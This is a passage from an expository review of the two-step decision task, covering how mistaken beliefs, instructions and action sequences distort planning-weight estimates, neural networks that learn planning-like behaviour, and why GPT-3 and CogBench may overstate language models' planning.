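A change in the value of *b* therefore affects the agent's preference 11 times as much as the same change in the value of *a*. When both states are worth 0.5, the agent chooses B 78% of the time, and B usually leads to *b*. Most of its wins after common transitions therefore come in *b* and make it much more likely to choose B again, while most of its wins after rare transitions come in *a* and have little effect on its next choice. When the agent chooses A, wins after rare transitions have the larger effect, but it chooses A much less often.

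The table gives the stay probabilities for both agents, with a learning rate of 0.5 for the one that believes in the unlucky symbol:

| What followed the choice | Learns less after rare transitions | Believes A is unlucky |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Rare transition, reward | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Common transition, no reward | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Rare transition, no reward | 0.55 | 0.69 |

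Both agents show a reward effect as well as an interaction between reward and transition. The hybrid model's planner cannot produce both, because outcomes affect its choices equally strongly after common and rare transitions. Adding a model-free learner can produce both, because its tendency to repeat rewarded choices adds to the planner's response after a common transition and opposes it after a rare one. The hybrid model therefore classified both agents as mixtures of planning and model-free learning when Feher da Silva and Hare fitted it to the agents' choices.

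This arithmetic also limits how much such a mistake can explain. For the agent with two learning rates, the reward coefficient is proportional to the difference between the rates and the interaction coefficient to their sum, so the reward effect can't be larger than the interaction, even if the agent ignores rare transitions. An agent that ignored them would match a hybrid player with a weight of 0.71 if λ is 1, or 0.59 if λ is 0.57, the median in Daw and colleagues' data. Their median weight was 0.39, so this mistake is probably not enough to explain the typical participant, though it could explain weights like those in the story versions.

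A different mistake, believing that the first-step choice alone determines the reward, would lower the score much further. Someone who believed this would estimate each option's chance of winning from its past wins and choose the better one. They would be using a model, but would behave exactly like a direct reward learner. Unless researchers specify in advance which wrong models people might hold, they can't use people's choices to refute the claim that everyone is planning.

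### Retesting the story instructions

Luna, Vadillo and Luque (2023), in *Model-free decision making resists improved instructions and is enhanced by stimulus-response associations*, gave the magic carpet instructions to 59 students. The students' choices showed a mixture of planning and model-free behavior, although the researchers had preregistered a prediction of pure planning. The students' reward-by-transition interaction was smaller than that of the 24 people in the original carpet experiment (p = 0.02), and their planning weights were about 0.25 lower on average (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.41).

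The reward effects in the two experiments did not differ significantly (p = 0.18), so the clearer difference is in how strongly people planned. Luna and colleagues agree that better instructions strengthen planning, but found a reward effect that the instructions did not remove.

They also checked whether the students had understood the rules. Leaving out the six who had answered a question wrongly made no meaningful difference to the results, so confusion about the rules is a less likely explanation. But a questionnaire about the rules could easily miss a belief that one carpet is unlucky, or a tendency to ignore what happens after a diverted flight.

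In another group of 59 students, each option always appeared on the same side of the screen, so participants could learn to associate it with a key. The reward effect was larger in this group than in the first (p = 0.039, one-tailed), as expected if the effect comes partly from habits of pressing particular keys. The evidence is weak, since a two-tailed test would not have reached significance, but it fits the smaller reward effect that Feher da Silva and Hare found when options swapped sides. The average planning weight, w, was almost the same in the two groups, so comparing w alone would not have revealed the difference.

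### People who have to work out the rules for themselves

*Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action* (Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues, 2022) studied people who at first knew nothing about how the task worked. The screen showed four circles. Participants chose the upper or lower circle with the arrow keys, then the left or right circle lit up, and pressing its key produced a coin or nothing. The common transition happened 80% of the time. The reward probabilities were usually 0.8 on one side and 0.2 on the other, and changed in blocks. Everyone played four sessions of 300 trials in a day, and the experimenters explained the rules to some of them before the last session.

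In the first session, the 67 healthy volunteers behaved like direct reward learners, with a reward coefficient of 1.17 and a nonsignificant interaction coefficient of 0.10. By the third session the interaction had grown, but only 10 people met a likelihood ratio test for planning. The experimenters explained the task to 41 of the remaining 57, and 21 of those 41 then met the test, compared with one of the 16 who received no explanation.

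This supports Feher da Silva and Hare's view that instructions strongly affect how much people appear to plan. But Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues reject the idea that people who appear model-free are generally planners with a wrong model. The simulated planners with wrong models showed strong interactions, whereas these volunteers at first showed a strong reward effect with no clear interaction. The reward effect also appeared from the start of the session, and it seems unlikely that people would immediately form a wrong model that happened to imitate a direct reward learner. Three models of planners with mistaken beliefs also fitted the choices worse than the standard models.

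These are good reasons to think that reward can directly reinforce a choice when people don't know how a task works. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues acknowledge that this is only indirect evidence about the original task, where participants hear the rules before they start. Their test for planning also has the usual weakness, because the transitions never changed. A person who had just heard the explanation could have followed the rule "while the left side is giving rewards, choose the upper circle" without predicting anything on each trial.

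The volunteers learned something about the transitions before their choices showed it. In the first session, they pressed the second-step key after 399 milliseconds if the transition was common and 514 if it was rare, so they were already preparing for the usual circle. In *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2020) recorded mouse movements and also found that people can know a task's structure without using it to choose. A low planning score therefore does not show that someone failed to learn where the options lead.

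People may still need to be told which feature of an option matters. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* describes 21 people who were told that the coloured shape they chose would affect what they saw next, but not that only its colour counted. As a group, they showed an effect of reward and no sign of planning.

The effect of instructions complicates the link between compulsivity and low planning scores. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues also tested 46 people with OCD, whose interaction, unlike the healthy volunteers', did not grow with experience. After the task was explained, 15 of the 41 who had not been planning met the test for planning, and planning increased about as much as it did in the healthy volunteers. People with OCD may have more trouble discovering how this task works than planning once they know. But the task was simpler than the original, and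 this could have hidden a difficulty with planning itself.

Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues also tested 42 volunteers on a version with transition reversals. Most found it too complex, and the explanation did not increase their planning. Reversals stop simple model-free strategies from looking like planning, but they may also make real planning in people too difficult to detect.

### Whether people plan more when planning is useful

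Many researchers explain intermediate weights by proposing that people understand the task but don't always find planning worth the effort. If planning does take effort, people should plan more when it earns them more. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested whether people learn from experience how useful planning is.

Their 140 students played a version of Kool and colleagues' redesigned task, in which two pairs of spaceships flew to the same two planets. Planning helps most when the pair changes from one trial to the next. For the first 125 trials, one group saw the pair change on 80% of trials and the other saw it repeat on 80%. Both groups then played another 125 trials in which the pair changed half the time.

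In this second phase, the mean planning weight was 0.79 in the group whose pairs had changed often and 0.67 in the other (p < 0.01, one-tailed). Held and colleagues conclude that people learn to plan more when planning is useful in their environment. They had confirmed with simulations that planning was slightly more useful when pairs changed often, with a correlation between planning weight and winnings of 0.17 in that condition and 0.04 in the other.

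The evidence comes almost entirely from the model fit. In a regression on whether people returned to the same planet, the groups did not differ in planning or model-free learning. The fitted tendency to repeat choices also differed between the groups (p = 0.046), so the students may have differed in something other than planning.

Held and colleagues respond to the criticism that people who look model-free may be using a wrong model. They argue that their result would be just as informative if people were choosing between an accurate model and an incorrect one that takes less effort, because people would still be weighing effort against benefits. This is a reasonable defence of their conclusion about adaptation, but accepting it means giving up the claim that a low w measures model-free learning. The result might also have nothing to do with effort. Students who saw the pairs change more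 often had more practice applying what they learned with one pair to the other, so they may have understood the task better.

In a 2023 brain-imaging study, Feher da Silva and Hare's group disputed the idea that planning takes more effort than repeating a rewarded choice. They found that instructions which produced more correct planning reduced mental effort, although more planning should have raised it if the idea were right. However, better instructions also save people the effort of figuring out the task, so total effort could fall even if each act of planning is still the harder option.

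They also re-examined the evidence that the ventral striatum combines model-free and model-based prediction errors, the main brain result of the 2011 experiment. They argue that flaws in the earlier analyses probably produced a spurious result, and their own analyses found no evidence of model-free prediction errors there. If they are right, the imaging evidence no longer independently supports reading an intermediate weight as a mixture of two systems. Their finding does not show that model-free learning is absent, since it could occur elsewhere in the brain or produce a signal too weak to detect.

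### Planned sequences of actions

People might also plan in larger units than the hybrid model allows. Dezfouli and Balleine proposed that habits can be sequences of actions that a goal-directed system selects as a whole. For example, an experienced driver decides to go home and then changes gear, signals and turns without deciding on each movement.

In the two-step task, a sequence might be "choose A, then press left". Suppose a player does this, a rare transition leads to *b*, and pressing left there wins. If the player judges the sequence by its result, the win makes them more likely to repeat it, which means choosing A again. An observer who looks only at the first step sees the player repeat a rewarded choice after a rare transition, as a direct reward learner would. Yet the player may have chosen the sequence because of the outcome they expected from it.

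The second-step choice can distinguish a player who repeats a whole sequence of key presses from a direct reward learner. If the player chooses A again and this time reaches *a*, the first will tend to press left there too, although the options in *a* are different, while the second will pick whichever option in *a* has the higher value. Sequences should matter most when the options keep their positions, because the same key presses then always select the same options. The larger reward effect that Luna and colleagues found with fixed positions could therefore come from sequences as well as from links between single options and keys.

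Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, designed two experiments to separate direct reinforcement of single actions from planning over action sequences. People planned whole sequences, but they also showed some direct reinforcement that the sequences could not explain. A reward effect in the original task could therefore come from either.

### Errors in the planning weight

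Wrong beliefs and action sequences are both examples of a more general statistical problem. The hybrid model has only a few parameters, and when people do something it leaves out, fitting the model shifts those parameters to compensate. Toyama, Katahira and Ohira showed that such omissions can bias the estimated balance between planning and model-free learning. Collecting more trials makes the biased estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

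The instruction experiments show signs of this problem. When Feher da Silva and Hare used the four previous trials to predict people's choices in the story versions, the results differed substantially from those of simulated players with the best-fitting hybrid parameters. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues found that explaining the task lowered λ by 0.23, although λ is a parameter of the model-free learner, which does not use such explanations. They suggest that the explanation made the second-step states more distinct in people's minds, so that the states gained values of their own. For the two story data sets, the comparison in *Active inference and the two-step task* favoured a different kind of planner, which also chooses actions for the information they might provide.

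Even an unbiased estimate can be too noisy to describe an individual. In 200 trials of the original task, a player who wins half the time has only about 30 rewarded rare transitions. In the earlier example, a player with a planning weight of 0.39 had a stay probability of 0.64 after these trials and 0.72 after rewarded common ones. A proportion based on 30 trials typically varies by about 0.09 by chance, which is more than the 0.08 difference between these probabilities. Shahar and colleagues (2019) found that ordinary estimates of planning are not very reliable when people repeat the task, and that adding response times to the fit improves them.

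Low reliability weakens every correlation with the score. The correlation a researcher can expect to observe is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of w × reliability of the other measure)

If w had a reliability of 0.4 and a symptom questionnaire had a reliability of 0.9, a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as 0.12. The score would then seem to account for 1.4% of the variation in symptoms between people instead of 4%. The small associations with compulsivity may therefore understate a real link. But if compulsive people more often misunderstand the instructions, the associations are also biased, and a larger or more reliable study would measure the effect of that misunderstanding more precisely without removing it.

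### Evidence that people look ahead

If people plan in the task, they should represent the coming states before they choose. Choices alone can't establish that they do, because people might instead work out the consequences when they first learn about the task, or while resting between trials, and then choose using stored values.

In 2015, researchers looked for such anticipation by scanning the brains of 20 people as they played a two-step task with pictures of faces, tools, body parts and scenes. Each category produces a recognisable pattern of brain activity, so the researchers could check whether the pattern for an upcoming picture was already present while a participant was choosing. In the study, model-based choices were associated with this kind of activity. The participants' choices also showed the usual mixture of reward effect and interaction.

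This is better evidence of planning than an interaction in the choices, because neither a reward-as-cue rule nor a simple latent-state strategy needs to represent the coming state. But it does not exclude the successor representation, which also uses predictions of upcoming states at the time of choice. It also does not show that people used the anticipated pictures to decide. They could have been preparing to respond to the pictures, as Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues' volunteers prepared for the usual circle before most of them showed any planning.

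Dual-task experiments interfere with planning directly, by having people do something else demanding, such as keeping numbers in mind, while they play the game. This reduces the interaction, but people still tend to repeat rewarded choices. The result fits the idea that planning needs working memory and model-free learning does not. It is hard to explain if everyone is planning with one of Feher da Silva and Hare's mistaken models, because those players need working memory too and should lose the tendency to repeat rewarded choices along with the interaction.

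But other strategies need memory too. Someone who follows a reward-as-cue rule while also doing a number task might remember the win and the choice that preceded it but forget which state they reached. Their reward-by-transition interaction would then shrink even though they had never planned.

Economides and colleagues (2015) found that practice removes the interference from a second task, and concluded that planning can become automatic. Akam and colleagues suggest instead that practised players have switched to a latent-state strategy. Both explanations predict an interaction that survives distraction, so the finding is consistent with both. Reversing the transitions after training could help tell them apart, because a practised planner would adjust much better than someone with only two fixed responses.

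Luna and colleagues add that participants given ordinary instructions may start with a wrong model of the task and gradually replace it during training, which would raise their planning score without changing how they make decisions. But training does not always raise the score. *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* reports that the balance stayed much the same after people trained on the two-step task.

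## Neural networks that learn to act like planners

Practice may change how people and animals decide in the two-step task, but researchers can't see directly what it has changed. They know exactly how they trained an artificial neural network, though, and can measure everything inside it. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a network on a version of the task with a model-free algorithm and found that its choices looked like a planner's. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) proposed that the brain might come to plan in the same way.

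### Two levels of learning

The network is recurrent, which means that its activity at each moment depends on its own previous activity as well as on its latest input:

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ; θ)

Here h is the activity of the network's 48 main units, x is the input, and θ is the set of weights (the strengths of the connections between units). The input consists of the current observation, the last action and the last reward. The network uses h to compute a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward.

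During training, the algorithm adjusts the network's weights by comparing the reward that followed an action with the network's estimate. If the reward was higher than the estimate, the adjustment makes the network more likely to take that action in similar circumstances. The algorithm is model-free because it never predicts where an action leads.

Wang and colleagues then froze the weights and tested the network on new episodes. It still adapted to rewards because its activity continued to change. A fixed formula can be a learning rule in the same way. In the update V ← V + 0.5 × (r − V), the number 0.5 stays constant while V moves toward each new reward, r. The frozen weights correspond to the 0.5, and the network's activity corresponds to V.

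This is in-context learning, in which a trained network adapts to information in its input while its weights stay fixed. Researchers call the whole arrangement meta-reinforcement learning because one learning algorithm produces another.

The algorithm a network learns can be very different from the one used to train it. In one of the 2018 simulations, the network chose between two options whose chances of reward held steady in some periods and kept switching in others. With its weights frozen, it adjusted to rewards faster in the switching periods. Its learning rates were orders of magnitude higher than 0.00005, the rate used to change the weights during training.

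The learned algorithm also depends on the tasks the network has practised. In 2016, Wang and colleagues trained some networks on pairs of options whose chances of reward added up to 1, so a loss on one option was evidence that the other was more likely to give a reward. These networks did better on such pairs than networks trained on unrelated options, but worse when the options were unrelated.

Some evidence suggests a similar division in the brain. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes an experiment with reversing rewards in which learning across sessions relied on changes in the connections of the orbitofrontal cortex, while learning within a session relied on its ongoing activity.

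### Planning-like choices after model-free training

The 2016 version of the two-step task had 75/25 transitions and a single option in each second-step state. One state gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. The better state was chosen at random for each 10-trial episode and didn't change during it. In the 2018 version, which followed the rats' port task, the transitions were 80/20 and the two reward probabilities had a 2.5% chance of swapping on each trial. Wang and colleagues trained each network for 10,000 episodes of 100 trials and tested it on 300 more episodes. They ran the simulation with eight networks that differed only in their random seeds. The transition probabilities were the same in every episode.

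In both studies, the frozen network's stay probabilities followed the planner's pattern, without the model-free learner's general tendency to stay after a reward. In the 2016 study, performance fell to chance when the researchers withheld the reward input, so the network must have been using the rewards it received during the episode.

A direct reward learner could show a false interaction on this schedule, since a correct choice in the 2018 version is rewarded 74% of the time and an incorrect one 26%. But it would also repeat its choices more often after rewards in general. The 2018 study added a lagged regression over five trials, which gave much the same pattern for the networks as for the rats, and concluded that this ruled out an alternative, model-free mechanism. The result does count against a reward-as-cue rule, which uses only the last trial.

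Daw and colleagues had found prediction errors in the human striatum that reflected planning, and the 2018 study tested whether the network's prediction errors did too. The researchers ran a planner and a model-free learner on the trials that one trained network had experienced, and compared their errors with the network's at each step. The planner's errors accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's errors, while the part of the model-free learner's errors that differed from the planner's accounted for practically none.

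Wang and colleagues concluded that the prefrontal cortex might learn its form of model-based reinforcement learning from model-free training driven by dopamine. If so, model-based and model-free learning need not be separate systems that compete for control, because model-free learning could have produced the model-based kind.

### Which algorithm the frozen network runs

A latent-state strategy, which estimates which second-step state is better and has a fixed response to each, would produce the same choices. In the 2018 task, a win in *a* could raise a network's estimate of the probability that *a* was better from 50% to 90%, or 88% after allowing for a possible swap, and the network could carry this number from trial to trial in its activity. Choosing A when *a* was better was the right response throughout the million training trials, so a model-free algorithm could build that response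 into the weights.

The comparison of prediction errors can't exclude this strategy. The planner that Wang and colleagues used as their standard did not learn the value of each second-step state separately, as Daw and colleagues' planner does. It inferred which state was better and calculated the expected reward from that. If it was 88% sure of *a*, it expected a reward in *a* with probability

0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1 = 0.80

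A latent-state agent with the same estimate would have the same expectation as the planner and be as surprised as the planner by a win or a loss. At the first step, the planner would expect to win with probability 0.68 if it chose A. A latent-state agent could have learned this probability from how often it had won when it was equally sure. The match is good evidence that the network inferred the better state, but we can learn little from it about whether the network then predicted where each option would lead.

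Wang and colleagues were more cautious about this in their 2016 paper than in the 2018 one. In 2016 they noted that Akam and colleagues had shown how a model-free system with a suitable representation of the task could produce the planning pattern, and wrote that "we suspect this may be how our network in fact operates". They expected training on more varied tasks to produce more explicit planning, and placed the algorithms that networks were likely to learn in a "grey area" between model-free and model-based.

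Another of the 2018 simulations supports their suspicion. In a task modelled on an experiment with monkeys, only one of two targets gave a reward, and which one did sometimes switched. At the start of each trial, the frozen network's activity fell into one of two clusters, depending on which target was currently rewarded. After a single reversed outcome, it jumped from one cluster to the other. The same kind of network can therefore learn to represent a latent state, although this task involved no choice between routes.

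Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, proposed that the activity of such networks generally represents how likely it is that the network is in each of the tasks it has practised. They compared an ordinary network with a second one. After every episode, they erased the second network's activity and gave it the identity of the current task. If the ordinary network carries over only its estimate of the current task, the two should behave alike. They did, both in a choice between two options, only one of which ever gave a reward, and in a corridor with a goal at one end or the other.

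These tasks were so simple that any competent strategy would have looked the same, so the experiment is weak evidence about how the network works inside. Alver and Precup also argue that their account explains the planning pattern, because a network needs a model of the transitions to keep its estimate accurate. But the network doesn't need one in the two-step task with fixed transitions. Suppose it chooses A, reaches *a* and wins. The probability of these events is 0.8 × 0.9 if *a* is the better state and 0.8 × 0.1 if *b* is. The transition probability of 0.8 cancels out when the two are compared, so the network can update its estimate correctly without knowing how often A leads to *a*.

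The most direct analysis is a conference poster by Ji-An and Mattar (2022), *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?* They trained recurrent networks on the task and fitted four families of models (model-free, reward-as-cue, model-based and latent-state) to the exact probability the networks gave each action. These probabilities carry more information than an animal's choices, which show only the option it took.

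The model-based and latent-state families fitted best, but only the latent-state model predicted probabilities consistent with the networks' from trial to trial. With more training, the networks' activity came closer to a latent-state representation.

Exact probabilities help because a planner that learns a separate value for each state changes its preference by different amounts than a latent-state agent does. Suppose the planner starts with both states at 0.5, has a learning rate of 0.5, and wins twice in *a*. The values are then 0.875 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*. If it next reaches *b* and gets nothing, the value of *b* falls to 0.25, and the difference between the states grows from 0.375 to 0.625. A latent-state agent is already nearly certain after the two wins that *a* is better. With the settings that Ji-An and colleagues used to train such networks for their 2025 study (rewards at 80%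 and 20%, and a 2.5% chance of a swap), the probability it assigns to *a* being better rises only from 0.91 to 0.95. Both agents move toward A, so a stay-probability plot would show the same direction of change for each.

This does not rule out a planner that takes its values from the inferred state, like the one in the 2018 study. If p is the probability that *a* is better, such a planner's preference for A in Ji-An and colleagues' version is

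0.6 × 0.6 × (2p − 1) = 0.36 × (2p − 1)

where one 0.6 is the gap between the transition probabilities and the other is the gap between the reward probabilities. Neither gap ever changes, so the preference depends only on p. A network that has learned a direct response to p can produce exactly the same choice probabilities without predicting a destination.

Transition reversals would not show whether a network plans, either. A network trained with them could learn which option to choose for each combination of better state and current transitions, without predicting each option's outcome first.

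Researchers can also build planning into a network. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* describes an extension of Wang and colleagues' model in which the network has a learned model of its environment and updates its policy from imagined experience. This mechanism is itself the evidence that the network plans.

Neural networks can also imitate a mixture of model-free and planning strategies. The review *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes a network with two pathways. Training pushes one toward a simple default policy, while the other learns to depart from that default when a goal requires it. In a lagged regression on the two-step task, the default pathway showed the model-free pattern and the other showed the planning pattern. The pathways differed by design in the complexity of their policies, which suggests that an intermediate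 planning weight could reflect a pull toward simpler policies as well as a mixture of two kinds of learning.

### A transformer that finds shortcuts

In *From Memories to Maps* (2025), Fang and Rajan looked for planning inside a network instead of inferring it from choices. They used a maze task rather than the two-step task. The network was given a record of another agent's exploration of a maze it had never seen, and then had to reach a reward there.

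The network is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, but with only three layers. It keeps a separate position for every item of input, whereas a recurrent network compresses the past into a single set of activities. In each layer, every position can draw information from earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. Each item except the last was a memory of one move: the starting place, the action, the place it led to and whether there was a reward. The last item, the query, gave only the network's current place, and the network had to choose an action from there.

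Fang and Rajan trained the network by supervised learning, giving it the best action as the correct answer each time. For the test, they froze the weights and used a new maze whose places had new codes, so the network could work out the maze only from the memories in its input.

They trained separate networks for two kinds of maze. One was an open five-by-five grid, where the reward could be on any square. The other was a branching tree with seven levels and up to 127 places, where the reward was always at the end of a branch. They left the full tree out of training and used it for the tests.

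In the grid, the network did nearly as well as possible after the reward had appeared in its input only once, even when it started at least six steps away. In the tree, it needed only a few encounters with the reward. It did better than two standard model-free learners that Fang and Rajan trained repeatedly on the same memories until the learners stopped improving. Those learners had no previous experience of similar mazes, so the network's advantage mainly reflects that experience.

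The network also found shortcuts. When the memories contained only a roundabout route to the reward, it took the shortest route in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random choices. These shortcuts often crossed squares missing from the memories. A direct reward learner has no values for places it has never visited, so this behaviour looks like planning with a map.

### Searching for values and routes

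Fang and Rajan first tested whether the network relied on stored values, as a model-free learner would. They defined a place's value as γᵈ, where d is the number of moves to the reward and γ is a number below 1, so places nearer the reward are worth more. They then trained a simple decoder to read this value from the activity at the query position.

The decoder was accurate in the grid, but it was more accurate when d was the straight-line distance. The network could move only up, down, left or right. A square two steps to the right of the reward and a square diagonally next to it are both two moves away, so they have the same value, but their straight-line distances are 2 and 1.4. The activity therefore seems to reflect where the squares are, and a decoder can estimate their values from that.

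In the tree, the decoded values were reliable only within two or three steps of the reward. The decoder worked best with γ at 0.4, which makes the value 0.010 five steps from the reward and 0.004 six steps from it. A difference that small would hardly help a network choose a direction.

Fang and Rajan next looked for evidence that the network works out a route when it has to choose. A planner that does this must use information about the places along the way. They estimated how strongly each memory influenced the chosen action. Memories of places near the current location and near the reward mattered most, while those in between had little or no influence. They then blocked the query from attending to all memories of a particular place, one layer at a time. The network could still choose correctly without memories of the places in the middle of the route.

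Together, the blocking result and the influence scores make it unlikely that the query position traces a path from start to goal, although blocking one place in one layer might miss information that the network also holds elsewhere. Fang and Rajan conclude that the strategy is neither standard model-free learning nor standard planning.

### Results stored with the memories

The network does much of its computation at the positions that hold the memories. As the memories pass through the layers, they gain information that was not in the original record, and the query reads this information when the network has to act. Fang and Rajan propose a different method for each kind of maze.

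In the grid, the network combines neighbouring moves until each memory contains the rough location of its squares. By the second layer, a decoder could place the current square to within about one square and accurately read the direction to the reward. It could also read position and direction from the memories. Blocking memories near the current square or the reward impaired the network's choices in the second layer, but not in the first or third. The network seems to compare the current position with the reward's, calculate the angle between them and move in that direction.

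This explains the shortcuts without assuming that the network searches for a route. The method works because the grids had no walls inside them, so heading toward the reward always brought the network closer. If the network relies on this method alone, it should fail when a wall blocks the direct line, as the successor agent failed when its route was blocked.

The path from the root of the tree to the reward has six places where the network has to turn left or right. Everywhere else in the tree, the best move is to go back toward the root. The network seems to mark the memories that belong to this path. When it has to act, it checks whether any marked memory includes its current place. If one does, it takes the turn stored in that memory. Otherwise, it goes back toward the root.

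Whether a memory belonged to the path could be decoded from it, as could the action that would reverse the recorded move. The reversing action is useful because a memory of moving away from the reward then also contains the way back. In the last layer, the query needed only the memories of its current place. Restricting it further to those on the path made no difference, whichever way the recorded move had gone, but restricting it to those off the path impaired the network's choices.

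The network's design prevents the memories from drawing on the query, so the network cannot have worked out the path for a particular starting place, and the markings have to be useful from anywhere in the maze. The network links moves from the reward back to the root before the query reads the result. This doesn't fit the usual definition of model-based planning, which requires computing an action's value at the time of choice. It does resemble planning, though, and a person who did it before a journey would probably say they had planned the route.

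Fang and Rajan contrast their conclusion with earlier work, including the 2016 paper, that inferred a form of planning from how trained networks behaved. This is a little unfair to the 2016 paper, which expressed doubt that its network planned. The maze results also don't show how the recurrent network works. The mazes had no rare transitions, the reward did not move during an episode, and nobody fitted a planning weight. A recurrent network also has no separate memory positions for storing intermediate results. Fang and Rajan accept that other settings might produce more typical planning.

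The warning about behaviour does apply to the two-step task. Taking a shortcut through unfamiliar squares seems to require more foresight than switching after a rewarded rare transition, yet the network could do it by calculating a direction. The maze study also adds a possible strategy, in which a player does most of the computation while storing its experiences, before it knows which choice it will face. A comparison between a planner and a direct reward learner would not include this strategy.

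### How a system was trained and how it decides

The two networks show that a system's training method does not determine how it later makes decisions. Wang and colleagues trained their network with a model-free algorithm, and it learned to infer hidden facts about the task. Fang and Rajan trained theirs on the best action from each place, the one a perfect planner would choose, and it learned to reproduce those actions without tracing a route.

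"Model-free" can therefore describe either training or a decision. Training is model-free if rewards shaped the network's weights without the help of a model, while a decision is model-free if it relies on values learned directly from past rewards. The hybrid model describes only how choices change during a session. If researchers fitted it to a frozen network, they would still get a learning rate and a planning weight, even though the algorithm that trained the network was no longer running.

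Wang and colleagues predict that disrupting dopamine signals during an animal's initial training should hinder the development of planning-like behaviour. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons only in mice that had already learned the task, so their experiment does not test this prediction.

The mouse stimulation result bears on how rewards reach the learned algorithm. In one version of the 2018 model, the network receives the dopamine-like prediction error as input instead of the reward itself. Artificially raising or lowering that signal changed the network's choices in a simulated gambling task, even with its weights frozen. In the mice, stimulation at the outcome had no detectable effect on the next choice. This favours the version in which the reward reaches the network by another route, such as the taste of the water.

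## Language models scored as planners: GPT-3 and CogBench

A large language model is a transformer trained to predict the next word in a large amount of text. Researchers can give it the two-step task by describing each trial in words and asking which option it chooses. Its weights stay fixed during the game, so any response to the rewards comes from in-context learning. Two studies that tested language models this way reported that some behaved like planners. But both studies named the first-step options after the places they usually lead to, and a simple rule about those names produces the planning pattern.

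### GPT-3's choices

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) tested GPT-3, an early language model with 175 billion parameters, on a series of psychology experiments. In their two-step task, the player takes a spaceship to planet X or planet Y and arrives at the chosen planet 70% of the time. Each planet has two aliens that give either treasure or junk, and each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts slowly. Binz and Schulz ran 200 games of 20 trials, adding GPT-3's answer and its result to the prompt after every choice. They set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to 0, so GPT-3 always gave its most probable answer.

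GPT-3 was less likely to repeat its choice after a rare transition than after a common one when it had found treasure (t(1982) = −6.16, p < 0.001), and more likely to when it had found junk (t(1814) = 2.33, p = 0.01). Binz and Schulz took these results to suggest that GPT-3 "relies on a deliberate model-based approach".

That conclusion is stronger than the two tests support, even on the usual interpretation of the task. Their degrees of freedom match a comparison of rare with common transitions after the same outcome, which tests for the reward-by-transition interaction. A mixture of planning and direct reward learning would also pass both tests. The result for junk is also fairly weak, since a p of 0.01 at that t value implies a one-tailed test.

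The 3,800 choices in these tests are also less independent than they look. At temperature 0, GPT-3 always gives the same answer to the same text. If the letters were the same in every game, all 200 games began with the same choice, and only four different records were possible after the first trial (two planets, each with treasure or junk). The 200 choices on the second trial would then include at most four different decisions. This repetition matters less later in the game, when the records differ more.

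Binz and Schulz found the result hard to reconcile with GPT-3's other behaviour. On three puzzles that invite a quick but wrong answer, GPT-3 gave the quick answer every time. They also tested whether it could use a stated causal structure. They told it either that substance A produces both B and C, or that B produces A, which produces C, and asked how often C would appear if someone added B by hand. The answer should depend on the structure, but GPT-3 made the same predictions for both. They warned that its answers often depended heavily on a problem's wording, and that the same might be true of the two-step task.

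### CogBench's score for planning

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) turned seven psychology experiments, including the two-step task, into a benchmark and tested 35 language models. Each model played 100 games of 20 trials, again at temperature 0. The researchers predicted staying from reward, transition type and their interaction, and called the interaction coefficient "model-basedness". They scaled it so that an agent choosing at random would score 0 and the average person 1.

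The commercial models that could do the task scored at least as high as people, and GPT-4 scored significantly higher. Larger models scored higher (coefficient for model size 0.481, p < 0.001), while the amount of training text and the inclusion of code made no significant difference. The researchers had to estimate the size of some commercial models. 24 of the 35 models were versions of LLaMA-2 or were developed from it, although the analysis allowed for such relationships.

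Coda-Forno and colleagues also asked five of the models to write out their reasoning before they chose. Telling the models to break the problem into smaller steps raised the planning score by 64.59% on average. An instruction called "take a step back", which told them to state the key concepts and principles and then reason from them, raised it by 118.59%. The researchers describe this analysis as preliminary. Some models did not keep to the required format once they could write freely.

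CogBench's explanation of the score overstates the evidence that the models plan. It treats choices that depend on the previous trial's second-step state and reward as a sign of model-based decisions, but the reward-as-cue strategy, a fixed rule based on how the last trial ended, also uses exactly those two facts.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also suggest that good performance in the task can indicate planning, but they note that model-free and model-based players win equally often in this design. A language model could collect more treasure just by choosing the better alien at the second step, where the two strategies agree.

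### Ships named after planets

The example prompt in *CogBench* introduces a search for treasure on foreign planets, where the player can trade with aliens whose chances of giving treasure change over time. It then lists the previous trips, one per line. For example, one line describes a trip on the ship to planet Y that ended at planet X, where alien D gave the player treasure. The prompt leaves out the 70% figure and any statement that ships sometimes end up elsewhere. After the list comes a question about which ship the player wants to take, the one to planet X or the one to planet Y. Once the player has landed, the question is which of two aliens to trade with.

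Each ship is thus named after the planet it usually reaches. People in the original experiment saw Tibetan characters and had to learn where each one led. A language model given this prompt could instead choose the name of the last planet visited if that trip brought treasure, and the other name if it brought junk.

| Last trip | Rule's next choice | Effect on the first-step choice |
|---|---|---|
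| Ship to X, arrived at X, treasure (common, reward) | X | Stay |
| Ship to X, arrived at Y, treasure (rare, reward) | Y | Switch |
| Ship to X, arrived at X, junk (common, no reward) | Y | Switch |
| Ship to X, arrived at Y, junk (rare, no reward) | X | Stay |

The same pattern appears after a trip on the ship to Y. The rule is a version of the reward-as-cue strategy that needs no learning, because the names determine all four responses from the start.

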